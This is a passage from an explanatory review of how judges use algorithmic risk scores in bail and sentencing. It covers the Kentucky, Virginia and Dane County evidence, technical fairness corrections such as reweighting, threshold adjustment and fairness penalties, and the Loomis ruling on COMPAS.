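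Albright's explanation is that a recommendation lets judges share the blame with the legislature if a released defendant commits a crime. The best evidence comes from people charged with a misdemeanour who had no risk factors. The "low risk" label gave judges no new information about them, yet the share released without money bail rose by 14 to 15 percentage points, from 66%.

Albright estimated that the recommendation raised the rate of lenient decisions by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. After adjusting for the exact score, the charge, the judge and other details, the difference was 8 points, with a margin of error of about 7 points. Before the law took effect, white and Black defendants with the same score had received similar bail decisions.

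If judges had followed every recommendation and set money bail for everyone else, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points more likely than white defendants to get money bail, because a larger share of them had high scores. The actual gap was 9.3 points. Most of the excess came from differences between judges. When Albright's model allowed the response to the law to vary by judge, the estimated racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Judges whose caseloads had a 10-point higher share of Black defendants responded to the recommendation about 4 points less strongly.

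It is unclear why those judges responded less. Albright suggests that they expected less political cover in racially mixed places. But the link with the racial make-up of the caseload was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for whether a county was rural, so the cause could be some other difference between urban and rural counties.

Albright (2025), a revised version of the paper, accounts for the fact that the law also made judges consider risk levels, which some had been ignoring. Judges had probably used the levels in about 80% of cases before the law. After adjusting for the remaining cases, Albright estimates that the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for people just below the high-risk cut-off, compared with 50% in the earlier version. The new abstract no longer mentions race, so the racial finding depends on the 2024 draft.

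Kentucky also tried taking the decision away from judges by automatically releasing people arrested for low-level offences. *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright, 2025) found that this cut the hours they spent in detention by 43%. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points. New arrests rose by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia introduced two risk scores into its sentencing guidelines in the early 2000s. One was meant to keep low-risk people convicted of nonviolent felonies out of jail and prison, and the other allowed longer sentences for high-risk sex offenders. Judges still made the final decision in both cases.

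Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, tested whether risk scores influenced judges' sentencing. They compared nonviolent offenders who scored just below the cut-off for a recommendation against incarceration with nearly identical offenders who scored just above it. Those just below, who received the recommendation, were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges followed fewer than half of all recommendations against incarceration.

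Stevenson and Doleac estimated the overall effect of Virginia's tool by comparing felony offenders who were eligible for a score with those who were not, before and after the state adopted it. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, and total incarceration stayed about the same. The *Online Appendix* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2023) reports that the share convicted of a new felony within three years rose by 0.8 percentage points, from a base of 19%. Reoffending should have fallen if the scores had helped judges pick out the most dangerous people. The rise could be due to chance, but the margin of error makes a fall of more than half a percentage point unlikely.

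One reason was the judges' treatment of young people. Youth is among the strongest predictors of reoffending, so young defendants get high scores, but judges traditionally see youth as a reason for mercy because they consider young people less to blame. Relative to older defendants, adopting the score raised the chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 by 4 percentage points and the length of their sentences by 12%. In a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, the increases were 15 percentage points and 53%.

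The appendix shows which other defendants judges favoured. It compares people's sentences with those of others who had the same risk score. The coefficients are logarithms, which convert to these percentages:

| Defendants | Difference in sentence, same score | Difference in sentence, same score, guideline sentence and judge |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +27% | +12% |
| Young | −25% | −23% |
| Female | −17% | −12% |
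| Married | −8% | −7% |

More than half of the racial difference disappears once the comparison accounts for the judge and the sentence the guidelines recommended. The remaining 12% might reflect discrimination or details of the crime that are missing from the records. These figures cover only the period after the score's adoption, so they don't show that the score caused the remaining difference.

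Across Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the score changed racial disparities, although they could not rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' sentences. Disparities did grow in the courts that seemed to respond most to the score, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more likely to be lenient with white defendants whose scores were high. In Kentucky, by contrast, the gap grew because judges with many Black defendants followed the recommendation less. Pressing judges to follow recommendations could therefore help Black defendants when the recommendation is lenient and hurt them when it is harsh.

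Virginia's score was also a weak predictor, with an AUC of 0.579, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Stevenson and Doleac built a machine-learning model with many more inputs, including race, and it reached only 0.591. They think prediction was hard because everyone in the group had committed a similar low-level offence. Because the score was weak, Virginia is a poor test of what a strong one could do, though it isn't obvious that anyone could have built a strong one for these cases.

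The sex-offender tool had the unintended effect of reducing incarceration and sentence lengths overall, even though it could only raise the recommended range. Judges had said in interviews that they face worse consequences for freeing someone who reoffends than for needlessly locking someone up. A low score may have protected them from blame if someone they freed reoffended, much like the recommendation in Kentucky.

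Judges relied on the nonviolent score less over time. Garrett and Monahan found in *Judging Risk* that Virginia judges varied widely in their use of it, and the judges they surveyed disagreed about whether risk scores belong in sentencing. In the published version of their study (2024), Stevenson and Doleac conclude that the score led to no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. In their simulations, if judges had strictly followed the score, incarceration would have fallen but young people's sentences would have been longer.

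### The Dane County trial

The Kentucky and Virginia studies had to separate the effect of a score from other changes happening at the same time, a problem that a randomized trial avoids. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai et al., 2020) describes the first such trial in a real court, in Dane County, Wisconsin. In randomly selected cases, the judge making the first release decision received the Public Safety Assessment, the tool San Francisco also used, and a recommendation based on its scores. In the other cases, the judge decided without either.

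*Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and algorithms, reports that the trial covered 1,891 cases (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026). Judges who got the recommendation followed it about 70% of the time. They would often have made the same decision without it, so the share of decisions it changed is smaller.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024) used the trial to compare a judge alone, a judge with the score, and the score alone. They counted a decision as wrong if it required cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it, or did not require it from someone who then got into trouble. Selective labels make these errors hard to count, because nobody knows how people given cash bail would have behaved without it.

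Random assignment gets around this when the aim is to compare a judge with and without the score. Imagine 100 cases of each kind:

| | Judge alone | Judge with score |
|---|---|---|
| No cash bail, later trouble | 20 | 18 |
| No cash bail, no trouble | 60 | 62 |
| Cash bail | 20 | 20 |

The cases that got the score were chosen at random, so both groups should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble without cash bail. With the score, 62 of these people avoided cash bail, compared with 60 without the score, so two fewer people had to post cash needlessly. The judge also released without cash bail two fewer people who went on to cause trouble. The researchers can calculate both improvements without knowing what anyone in the bottom row would have done.

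In the real trial, seeing the score did not make judges' decisions on cash bail more accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report no significant change in either kind of error for any race or for either sex. A small effect could still have gone undetected. They report rates close to 30% for the main outcomes, and with about half the cases in each group, the margin of error on a difference would be roughly plus or minus 4 percentage points. The margin would be wider for Black defendants alone, so the trial is better evidence against a large racial effect than against a modest one.

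The score alone did worse than the judge alone. It made more errors overall and would have required cash bail from more people who didn't need it. Replacing the judge with a large language model also gave worse results. These findings are less certain than the comparison of judges with and without the score, because when the judge required cash bail and the algorithm would not have, we don't know what the person would have done if released without it.

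This result can be reconciled with the New York study by Kleinberg and colleagues, which simulated large gains from following an algorithm, because the two studies tested different tools. Kleinberg and colleagues fitted a machine-learning model to New York's own records and compared it with judges at the same rate of release. The Public Safety Assessment is a nine-factor checklist with weights rounded to whole numbers, and Dane County's recommendations also depended on the score cutoffs officials had chosen.

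*Triage Score* (2026) uses data from another trial of the same tool to assess the tool and look for ways to improve it. The paper also gives a warning that applies to most bail research. A defendant may stay in jail because of other charges even when the judge doesn't require cash, so a study that measures only bail decisions can find a change even though the same people are still in jail.

### Whether people read a score differently by race

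Courts rarely record why a judge overruled a score, so researchers have turned to experiments. In 2019 the computer scientists Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people online to estimate defendants' risk, with or without an algorithm's advice. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise the results, the advice made people's predictions more accurate, but still less accurate than the algorithm's. It lowered false positive rates for both Black and white defendants, but its effect on high-risk defendants differed by race. People weighted the score differently depending on the defendant, and tended to raise their estimates for Black defendants and lower them for white ones.

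The experiment shows that an identical score can lead to unequal judgements, which an audit of the software would not reveal. It is weaker evidence of how large the effect is in court, because the participants were not judges, they read short descriptions, and their answers sent nobody to jail. Judges have more experience, but they also see the defendant in person and may face an election. In another experiment from 2019, people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice, so the algorithm's influence may depend heavily on how researchers set up the task.

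The results of the field studies partly match Green and Chen's. Judges in Virginia were more often lenient with white defendants who had high scores. In Kentucky, though, most of the racial gap came from differences between judges, which can't be detected in an experiment where all participants see similar cases.

Judges may also use a score to defend a decision they already prefer. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) drew on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts, who worked under heavy caseloads and public scrutiny, and found that they cited scores selectively in pretrial hearings to justify harsh conditions. A score used this way wouldn't change the outcome, but it could make the decision look more objective than it was and make it harder for a defendant to challenge.

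### Scores compared with judges alone

Overruling a score isn't necessarily a mistake. A judge may have information the tool lacks, such as how serious a threat was, or may care about something other than risk, as Virginia's judges did when they showed leniency to young people. Stevenson and Doleac argue that earlier research may have exaggerated judges' errors by treating such leniency as bad prediction. This criticism applies less to the New York study, because the law there allowed judges to consider only the risk of missing court, although they may also have been reluctant to jail young people.

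Some overruling seems to be plain error. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2025 study of 62 bail judges by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang. Only a minority of the judges did better than the algorithm when they overruled it. These judges were less likely to release people with aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The others were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicted little. A model built to imitate New York's judges also made better decisions than the judges did, presumably because it followed their general rules without their day-to-day inconsistency.

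Reviews that combine many field studies are slightly more favourable to risk scores than the Virginia and Dane County results. One review of 22 studies found 37% lower odds of incarceration and 15% lower odds of reoffending with risk tools. The reviewers rated the evidence as weak because more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. A 2024 review of 21 articles found little sign that the tools affected racial groups differently, but the reviewers also reported a shortage of good studies.

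The better-designed studies offer little evidence that judges follow risk scores blindly, or that scores make their decisions much more accurate or fair. Judges can also be biased without a score. In New York, Arnold and colleagues found that most judges released white defendants more often than Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. If a court like Dane County's stopped using its score, its judges would probably make much the same decisions as before, including any biased ones. If it kept the score, it would still need to find out which judges overrule it and for which defendants, because a statewide average can hide differences between counties like those in Kentucky.

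## Changing the model: technical remedies and their costs

Builders can try to make a score fairer, though they can't control how judges use it. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) lists three points where they can intervene: before fitting, by changing the training data; during fitting, by adding a fairness condition; and after fitting, by adjusting the model's output.

One way to change the data is to make some people count for more than others. In a method associated with the computer scientists Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders, each person gets the weight

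(share of people in the group × share of people with the outcome) ÷ share of people with both.

The invented court used earlier to illustrate race-blind models had 100 Black and 100 white defendants, of whom 42 and 26 had a new arrest, or 34% overall. A Black defendant with a new arrest therefore gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.34 ÷ 0.21 = 0.81, and a white defendant with one gets 1.31. Black defendants without a new arrest get 1.14, and white defendants without one get 0.89. In the weighted data, both groups have an arrest rate of 34%.

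A race-blind model fitted to the weighted data predicts 44.3% for people with an earlier arrest and 25.5% for everyone else, instead of 46.7% and 23.6%. The gap between the groups' average scores falls from 6.9 points to 5.6. Some of the gap remains because more of the Black defendants have an earlier arrest, and reweighting doesn't change that.

A fairness condition works differently. With a fairness penalty, the fitting software minimises

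prediction error + λ × gap between groups,

where λ sets how much the gap matters. Suppose one model is wrong for 30% of people and has a 20-point gap in false positive rates, while another is wrong for 32% and has a 5-point gap. If λ is 0.1, the totals are 0.320 and 0.325, so the software picks the more accurate model. If λ is 0.2, they are 0.34 and 0.33, and it picks the more even one. Someone has to choose λ, and that is a decision about values. Hester, Ridgeway and Labrecque (2025), in *Fairness Regularized Risk Assessment Models*, add a penalty of this kind to logistic regression for criminal risk scores.

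### Separate thresholds, worked through

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, leave the fitted model alone and change only the thresholds. In this invented example, a score means the same risk in both groups, and each group has 200 people:

| Score | Risk | Group A, reoffend | Group A, do not | Group B, reoffend | Group B, do not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
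| High | 83% | 50 | 10 | 30 | 6 |
| Medium | 50% | 30 | 30 | 18 | 18 |
| Low | 25% | 20 | 60 | 32 | 96 |
| Total | | 100 | 100 | 80 | 120 |

If a court detains everyone with a medium or high score, the false positive rate is 40% in Group A and 20% in Group B. The false negative rate is 20% in Group A and 40% in Group B. ProPublica found roughly this pattern in Broward County.

Raising the threshold for Group A to "high" lowers its false positive rate to 10%, below Group B's, but raises its false negative rate to 50%. No pair of fixed thresholds makes both rates match, unless the court detains everyone or no one. Hardt and his co-authors solve this by making some decisions at random. The court detains everyone in Group A with a high score and a randomly chosen third of those with a medium score. On average, the random third adds 10 people who would reoffend and 10 who would not to those detained,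 so Group A's false positive rate becomes 20% and its false negative rate 40%, the same as Group B's.

The lottery does more harm than the single threshold if the court thinks missing a reoffender is twice as bad as detaining someone needlessly. Under the single threshold, the court detains 64 people needlessly and misses 52 reoffenders, for a total harm of 64 + 2 × 52 = 168. With the lottery, it detains 44 needlessly and misses 72, for a total of 188. No other way of equalising both rates with these scores does less harm. The lottery also frees 40 people in Group A with a 50% risk, while everyone in Group B with the same risk is detained.

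If its scores were fine-grained enough, a court that wanted to equalise only the false positive rates could usually do so by setting one fixed threshold for each group, without deciding any cases by lottery.

The method requires only each person's score, group and outcome, so a county could apply it to COMPAS, whose formula is secret, without the company's help. Hardt and colleagues prove that if the original score is the best possible predictor, adjusting its thresholds gives the best possible decisions that satisfy error-rate balance. They argue that requiring this balance gives builders a reason to collect better data about the group the tool predicts worst, because the tool's performance on that group limits the result.

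### What the constraints cost in Broward County

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, estimated how much additional crime such rules would lead to. They fitted a race-blind model to 3,377 Black and white defendants from the Broward data to predict arrest for a violent crime within two years. It ranked people slightly better than COMPAS did, with an AUC of 0.75 compared with 0.73.

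They then supposed that the county would detain 30% of defendants, about the share to whom COMPAS gave a medium or high score for violence. With one threshold for everyone, the county would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those with no later violent arrest, the shares would be 32% and 14%. For each of three fairness constraints, the researchers found the thresholds that prevented as much violent crime as possible while still detaining 30% of defendants. They repeated the exercise on 100 random splits of the data, testing each time on people they had left out of the fitting.

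| Constraint | Share of detained people who were low risk | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Demographic parity among people with similar numbers of earlier convictions | 10% | 4% |

Out of 1,000 defendants, the county would detain 300. Under demographic parity, 51 of those 300 would be people whom a single threshold would have released, and 51 riskier people would go free in their place. Of the constraints, the one that compares only people with similar records requires the fewest such swaps, because it leaves in place any racial difference that comes from the records themselves.

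"Low risk" here means below the single threshold, so some of these people may have been only slightly less risky than those they replaced. The estimates also depend on keeping the detention rate at 30%. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that a county could instead raise the threshold for everyone, collect better data, or make each mistake less harmful by replacing jail with community supervision. The sample probably contains some of the extra reoffenders that Barenstein later found in ProPublica's files, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

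In federal data, some corrections appear to reduce accuracy much less. In 2020 Skeem and Lowenkamp, who had earlier defended the use of criminal history in risk scores, compared three strategies on a matched sample of 67,784 Black and white people under federal supervision. One left race out of the model, one included it, and one removed its effects statistically. All three predicted arrest for a violent crime about equally well, with AUCs of 0.71 to 0.72, but the correlation between score and race ranged from 0 to 0.21.

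The choice of strategy therefore had little effect on how well the scores ranked people and mainly affected the balance between equal positive predictive values and equal false positive rates. Skeem and Lowenkamp found that including race in the model could improve calibration and reduce the imbalance in error rates. A model that includes race can account for a factor, such as an earlier arrest, being less predictive in one group than in another.

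These results don't contradict the Broward estimates. AUC measures ranking across the whole range of scores, whereas Corbett-Davies and his co-authors estimated how many crimes would follow from particular detention decisions. A small change in ranking near the threshold can change who goes to jail without much effect on the AUC.

### Is the cost overstated?

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai object that such calculations treat arrests as crimes, so part of the measured cost may come from biased labels.

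They begin by trying to show that race causes higher COMPAS scores. Their data contain 60,789 scores, with up to three for each assessment. They compared Black people with everyone else in three ways:

- Weighting. If the Black people in the data are younger, young Black people count for less and young people of other races count for more until the ages match.
- Matching. Each Black person is paired with a similar person of another race, and people without a good match drop out.
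- A causal forest. Software repeatedly splits the data into small sets of similar people and compares scores by race within each set.

By these methods, Black people's scores were 12% to 19% higher than those of otherwise similar people. The article says the comparison holds criminal history constant, but its table of variables has no measure of earlier arrests or convictions, only sex, year of birth, marital status, custody status and similar details. The estimates could therefore include the effect of longer criminal records, which would explain the conflict with Rudin and colleagues' findings.

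Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also trained a logistic regression on the scores, which widened the gap. Black people were 2.1 times as likely as others to have a high score in the data, and 2.7 times as likely in the model's predictions. Biased labels are one possible reason, but converting probabilities into yes-or-no ratings can have the same effect. If 55% of one group and 45% of another have high scores, and a model's only input is group membership, its most accurate option is to rate everyone in the first group high and no one in the second.

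Next they searched for models that satisfied demographic parity. The most even one was right for 52.5% of Black people, down from 76.0%, and for 78.2% of others, down from 81.9%. These figures measure agreement with COMPAS's own ratings, because the main dataset does not record who was arrested later. To check the models against new arrests, the researchers used a corrected version of ProPublica's two-year file. They also repeated the search with error-rate balance as the goal. Their counts, with "high risk" as the positive rating, come to:

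| | Before parity | After parity | Before error-rate balance | After error-rate balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people rated high risk, out of 621 | 218 | 14 | 296 | 156 |
| Others rated high risk, out of 623 | 82 | 9 | 135 | 63 |
| Rearrested but rated low risk, out of 441 | 231 | 421 | 151 | 261 |
| Not rearrested but rated high risk, out of 803 | 90 | 3 | 141 | 39 |

The parity model made the groups nearly equal by rating almost nobody high risk, so it missed 95% of the people who were rearrested. Releasing nearly everyone might be a reasonable policy, but a county could adopt it without a risk score.

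The search for error-rate balance gives their argument more support. Accuracy hardly fell, with total mistakes rising from 292 to 300, but the model missed 110 more people who were rearrested and gave 102 fewer needless high ratings. Whether that trade-off is good depends on how much worse it is to miss a reoffender than to give someone a needless high rating. The error rates also remained unequal, with false positive rates of 8% for Black people and 3% for others, and false negative rates of 51% and 72%. Much of the change came from giving fewer high ratings to everyone, which a county could do by moving a single threshold.

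Their wider argument also depends on the true rates of reoffending. They say they know of no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate, which would make demographic parity a sensible target. In the corrected file, 42% of the Black people and 29% of the others had a new arrest. If both groups actually reoffended at 42%, police must have missed about 13 reoffenders in every 100 people who were not Black. The right correction would then be to rate more of those people high risk, but the parity model cut the number rated high risk from 82 to 9. That model could be justified only if most of the recorded arrests, across all races, were misleading.

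Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite figures showing that Black people account for 29% of drug arrests but about 12.5% of illegal drug users, so for drug offences some of the measured loss from imposing fairness may well be false. But Corbett-Davies and his co-authors counted only arrests for violence, and the records from 16 states showed no general tendency for police to arrest Black offenders more readily for violent crimes. The objection that the labels are biased is therefore weaker against the Broward estimates than against accuracy figures based on all arrests.

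Cofone and Khern-am-nuai acknowledge that a correction can be too large, but they claim that fairness does not reduce safety as long as the correction is no larger than the bias in the arrests. That is plausible, but using it requires an estimate of the bias for each offence, which they don't have. They show that predicting arrests less accurately need not lead to more crime, but they don't show that the correction has no effect on safety.

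### Evening out patrols in Indianapolis

A fairness penalty can also be added to a patrol forecast. In 2018 Mohler, Raje and colleagues, including PredPol's founders, tested one on Indianapolis crime records in *A penalized likelihood method for balancing accuracy and fairness in predictive policing*. They were responding to the worry that the aftershock term in PredPol's software could amplify biased arrests. In addition to the disparity for Latino residents described earlier, they calculated that, without a correction, Black residents would have received 1.5 to 2.5 times as much patrol as white residents.

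The researchers subtracted a penalty from the measure of how well PredPol's formula fits the recorded crimes. The penalty grows as each group's share of patrols moves away from its share of the population. A large enough penalty makes patrols match the city's demographics, but it also makes the forecasts less accurate.

The criminologist Andrew Wheeler reached a similar result with a different method. In *New preprint* (2018), he set a limit on racial inequality and used software to choose the best patrol areas within it. In a hypothetical case, when patrols had to be fully proportional to the population, the chosen areas covered 17 crimes instead of 30. He describes the losses in the Indianapolis study as similarly steep. He thinks a more realistic aim is for a police department to be able to promise that its forecasts won't make existing disparities worse.

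Matching patrols to population applies demographic parity to places, so it ignores real differences in crime. If the records exaggerate those differences, part of the measured loss in accuracy is just a poorer fit to faulty data. The penalty limits how far a feedback loop can widen differences in patrol levels between areas, but unlike filtering out some of the incidents patrols discover, it does not bring the forecast closer to the true crime rates.

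### Choosing among similar models in Catalonia

The methods so far all give up some accuracy for fairness. Another option is to look for models that are about equally accurate and pick the fairest. There are often many such models, because different combinations of weights can predict an uncertain outcome about equally well.

Singh and Castillo tried this with RisCanvi, which Catalan prisons have used since 2009. It combines 43 factors by logistic regression, 20 of them fixed, such as age at first offence, and 23 that can change, such as education. The results inform decisions on parole, prison conditions and rehabilitation. With their new set of labels, the researchers built simpler models in two steps:

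1. Software searched for a scoring rule with whole-number points and as few mistakes as possible. No points could be negative, so that a worse answer could never lower the score and progress in rehabilitation could never raise it.
2. It then searched among rules whose error was at most one percentage point higher. Among these, it looked for the rule with the smallest gap in either false positive or false negative rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality.

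They ran the search from ten starting points and ended up with 78 rules. They tested these on 1,881 people released in 2019, 29% of whom reoffended within five years:

| | RisCanvi | Most accurate simple rules | Lowest score from the 78 fairer rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71.5% | 64.6% | 71.2% |
| Balanced accuracy | 55.3% | 70.0% | 70.6% |
| False positive rate | 5.2% | 43.0% | 27.8% |
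| False negative rate | 84.3% | 17.0% | 31.1% |
| Largest gap in false positive rates | 7.5 points | 2.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Largest gap in false negative rates | 15.0 points | 5.9 points | 5.9 points |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of reoffenders rated high risk and the share of non-reoffenders rated low risk. It exposes RisCanvi's main weakness, that the tool rates nearly everyone low risk and misses 84% of reoffenders. An audit had recommended a more complex machine-learning model, but that model did no better than the simple rules on this measure, at 70.7%, and had larger gaps in false positive rates.

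By the rates in the table, the new approach would have found about 375 reoffenders among the people released in 2019, compared with about 85 for RisCanvi, but it would also have wrongly flagged about 370 people instead of about 70. Some of the difference comes from the tools' different thresholds. Lowering RisCanvi's threshold would also have caught more reoffenders, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain that alone would have achieved.

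The evidence for the fairness search itself is mixed. In the training data, the most accurate simple rules had a 30-point gap in false positive rates, and the fairer rules together with the lowest-score policy reduced it to 14 points. Among the people released in 2019, the gap was only 2.5 points before any search for fairer rules. A gap that varies so much between periods needs checking over several years.

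### When equally good models disagree

If 78 rules are about equally good, a prisoner might reasonably ask why one of them should decide his case. Singh and Castillo measured how much the rules agreed about each person by calculating the share of pairs of rules that gave the same rating. If 60 rules rate someone low risk and 18 rate him high, 1,923 of the 3,003 possible pairs agree, or 64%.

Agreement averaged 91% across everyone in the test, and all 78 rules gave the same rating for nearly 70% of people. Agreement could be as low as 57% if each rule were wrong for 30% of people and the mistakes were spread as evenly as possible. The rules assigned quite different points to the same factors, but they tended to be wrong about the same people. Most disagreements concerned people close to the threshold.

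Earlier studies found more disagreement on other data, including the COMPAS files. The Catalan search covered only some of the possible rules, and the software stopped before proving it had found the best ones. A prisoner whom all 78 rules rated high might still have got a low rating from an equally accurate rule that the search missed.

For the disputed cases, Singh and Castillo propose giving each person the lowest score any of the rules produces, so that someone is rated high risk only if every rule rates them high risk. They base this on the legal principle of resolving doubt in the defendant's favour, and argue that prisoners rarely have the information to challenge a score themselves. Compared with the most accurate simple rules, this policy would have wrongly flagged about 200 fewer of the people released in 2019 and missed about 75 more reoffenders.

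The policy had better balanced accuracy than averaging the rules or choosing one at random. But a prison service could also flag fewer people by raising the threshold of a single rule, and the study did not compare the policy with that option. Singh and Castillo suggest that the policy works well partly because most people don't reoffend, and partly because the training data lacked recently released people who had not reoffended. The rules may have predicted reoffending too often. If so, a higher threshold could have much the same effect as the policy.

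### What an adjusted model can't repair

None of these methods measures what people actually did, so error rates that are equal across groups in arrest records may still differ for actual reoffending. Estimating whether detained people would have reoffended if released, or accounting for unreported crimes, requires separate corrections and extra information.

Data on scores, groups and outcomes also can't show whether a gap needs correcting. Hardt and colleagues prove this with two imaginary cases. In one, the most accurate score adds points for something like the language a person speaks at home, which doesn't affect the outcome but reveals the person's group. In the other, the score uses only wealth, which affects the outcome directly and also differs between groups. Many people would call the first score profiling and accept the second. But scores, groups and outcomes follow exactly the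 same pattern in both cases, so any test that uses only those three things must give the same result for both. Telling them apart requires knowing what the inputs mean and how they affect the outcome.

A fairer score can also be misused. RisCanvi is meant to assist staff, who may lower a score and explain why. But according to reports that Singh and Castillo cite, prosecutors have used the original high score to oppose parole even after staff had lowered it.

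### Using race in the correction

Most of these corrections require data on people's race at some stage. Separate thresholds require it for every decision, and a Black defendant may go free while an equally risky white defendant goes to jail. Corbett-Davies and his co-authors expect that US courts would apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, to such a rule, and they see this as a reason to prefer a single threshold. A team of Stanford researchers, quoted in Issues in Science and Technology's *What is "Fair"?*, said that giving white people higher scores than equally risky Black people would violate equal treatment. The article itself calls the ethical and constitutional question difficult and open.

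In practice, sex is treated differently from race. New America's *Designing Equitable Algorithms for Criminal Justice Reform* notes that some places already use separate risk tools for women, as federal prisons do with PATTERN. The statistical argument for using race can be much the same, as Skeem and Lowenkamp's results suggest, but using race carries more legal risk.

Reweighting and fairness penalties need data on race only while the builder fits the model, so the finished formula can ignore race and apply one threshold to everyone. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, drawing on Hellman, argue that US law probably allows builders to use race in deciding which other factors a model should include. They also argue that courts should not treat a constraint as affirmative action, because it only removes bias that the model introduced. This second argument depends on their evidence that models like COMPAS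 add bias, which they got by testing a substitute because the real formula is secret.

A search like the one in Catalonia may be easier to defend in court. A builder could compare the error rates of several equally accurate formulas across racial groups, then choose one that doesn't use race and apply it to every defendant. A defendant who scored higher under that formula could still challenge the choice, because the builder made it partly for its effect on racial groups.

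## Courts, regulators and bans

Defendants can challenge a risk score as wrong or unfair, but American courts have given them little help. In the best-known ruling, *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing.

### Loomis and the secret formula

Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge's background report on Loomis showed high COMPAS scores on all three risk scales. It also included a warning that scores should not determine how severe a sentence is or whether someone goes to prison. The judge still cited the scores, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, in ruling out probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison and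 five of supervision.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that using the scores had violated his right to due process, meaning fair legal procedure, and he gave three reasons:

- He could not check the accuracy of a score whose formula was a trade secret. The court replied that he could check the inputs, because his report listed 21 questions and answers about his record, such as his 12 earlier arrests. He could also argue that other evidence showed the score to be wrong.
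- The score described a group of similar offenders rather than him. The court agreed that COMPAS can identify only high-risk groups, but thought that a judge who weighed a score alongside other evidence would end up with a fuller picture of the individual.
- COMPAS took his sex into account. Neither side knew exactly how, though the state said that it compared each offender with others of the same sex. The court held that this made the scores more accurate for everyone, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex.

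The Broward data support the court's view that accounting for gender improves accuracy, since women there reoffended less often than men with the same score. But Loomis had not claimed a violation of equal protection, the constitutional rule against discrimination by government. Accuracy might not have been enough to defeat that claim, because in *Craig v. Boren* the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that set a higher beer-buying age for men than for women, despite the state's statistics on young men and drunk driving.

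The Wisconsin court upheld the sentence but set limits. Judges may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They may consider it when deciding whether an offender can live safely under supervision, as long as it is not the deciding factor, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence. Any report that includes COMPAS scores must also warn the judge that:

- the company has kept the weights and the method of calculation secret;
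- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals;
- some studies have asked whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high risk;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has finished testing it on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant checking as populations change;
- its developers designed it for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

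Wisconsin had chosen COMPAS for its corrections staff in 2012, so four years had passed without a completed local test.

Two justices agreed with the result but wrote separately. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack stressed that judges may consider a score but may not rely on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges to explain a tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record each time they used it. She also criticised her colleagues for refusing a brief from Northpointe, arguing that the court needed the help because neither side's lawyers had been able to explain how COMPAS worked.

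*Algorithmic Injustice* (Freeman, 2016), a law-review note, argued that the court had failed to protect due process. The court's answer on secrecy is the weakest part of the ruling. Loomis could confirm that he had been arrested 12 times, but he could not check how much each arrest added to his score or whether the software added it up correctly. The Dutch tool OxRec, for example, turned correct answers into wrong scores for years because its formulas had been swapped.

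The warnings also include no guidance on how judges should act on them. A judge who reads that COMPAS may overrate minority offenders still doesn't know whether to treat a Black defendant's score of 8 as a 7, and adjusting it because of his race could be unlawful. The line between considering a score and relying on it is also hard to apply, because a judge who lets the score decide a close case has relied on it, but a score that never changes a decision serves no purpose. The trial judge avoided this problem by saying the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS.

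The court's best argument was that the alternative is often a judge's intuition, which a defendant can't inspect either. But a judge has to give reasons for a sentence, and an appeal court can review those reasons, while COMPAS scores come with no explanation.

Loomis petitioned the US Supreme Court in October 2016. According to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, his petition objected to the tool's use of race as well as gender. The Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, so the Wisconsin Supreme Court's ruling binds only that state's courts.

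### Intent and disparate impact

US law recognises two kinds of discrimination claim. The first requires proof of intent. Under the Constitution's equal protection clause, a person challenging a race-neutral policy has to show that officials adopted it at least partly because it would harm a racial group, not just that they knew it would. The second, called disparate impact, concerns a policy's unequal effects, whatever its makers intended.

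Suppose a county's risk tool gives high ratings to 40% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants. In a typical disparate-impact case, the county would have to show that the tool served an important purpose, such as predicting missed hearings. The challenger could still win by showing that another formula would predict equally well with a smaller gap, say 33% and 24%. Searches like the one in Catalonia could produce such evidence. Under the intent test, the better formula would matter only if it helped prove that the county chose the worse one in order to harm Black defendants, which would be very hard to prove about a tool that leaves race out.

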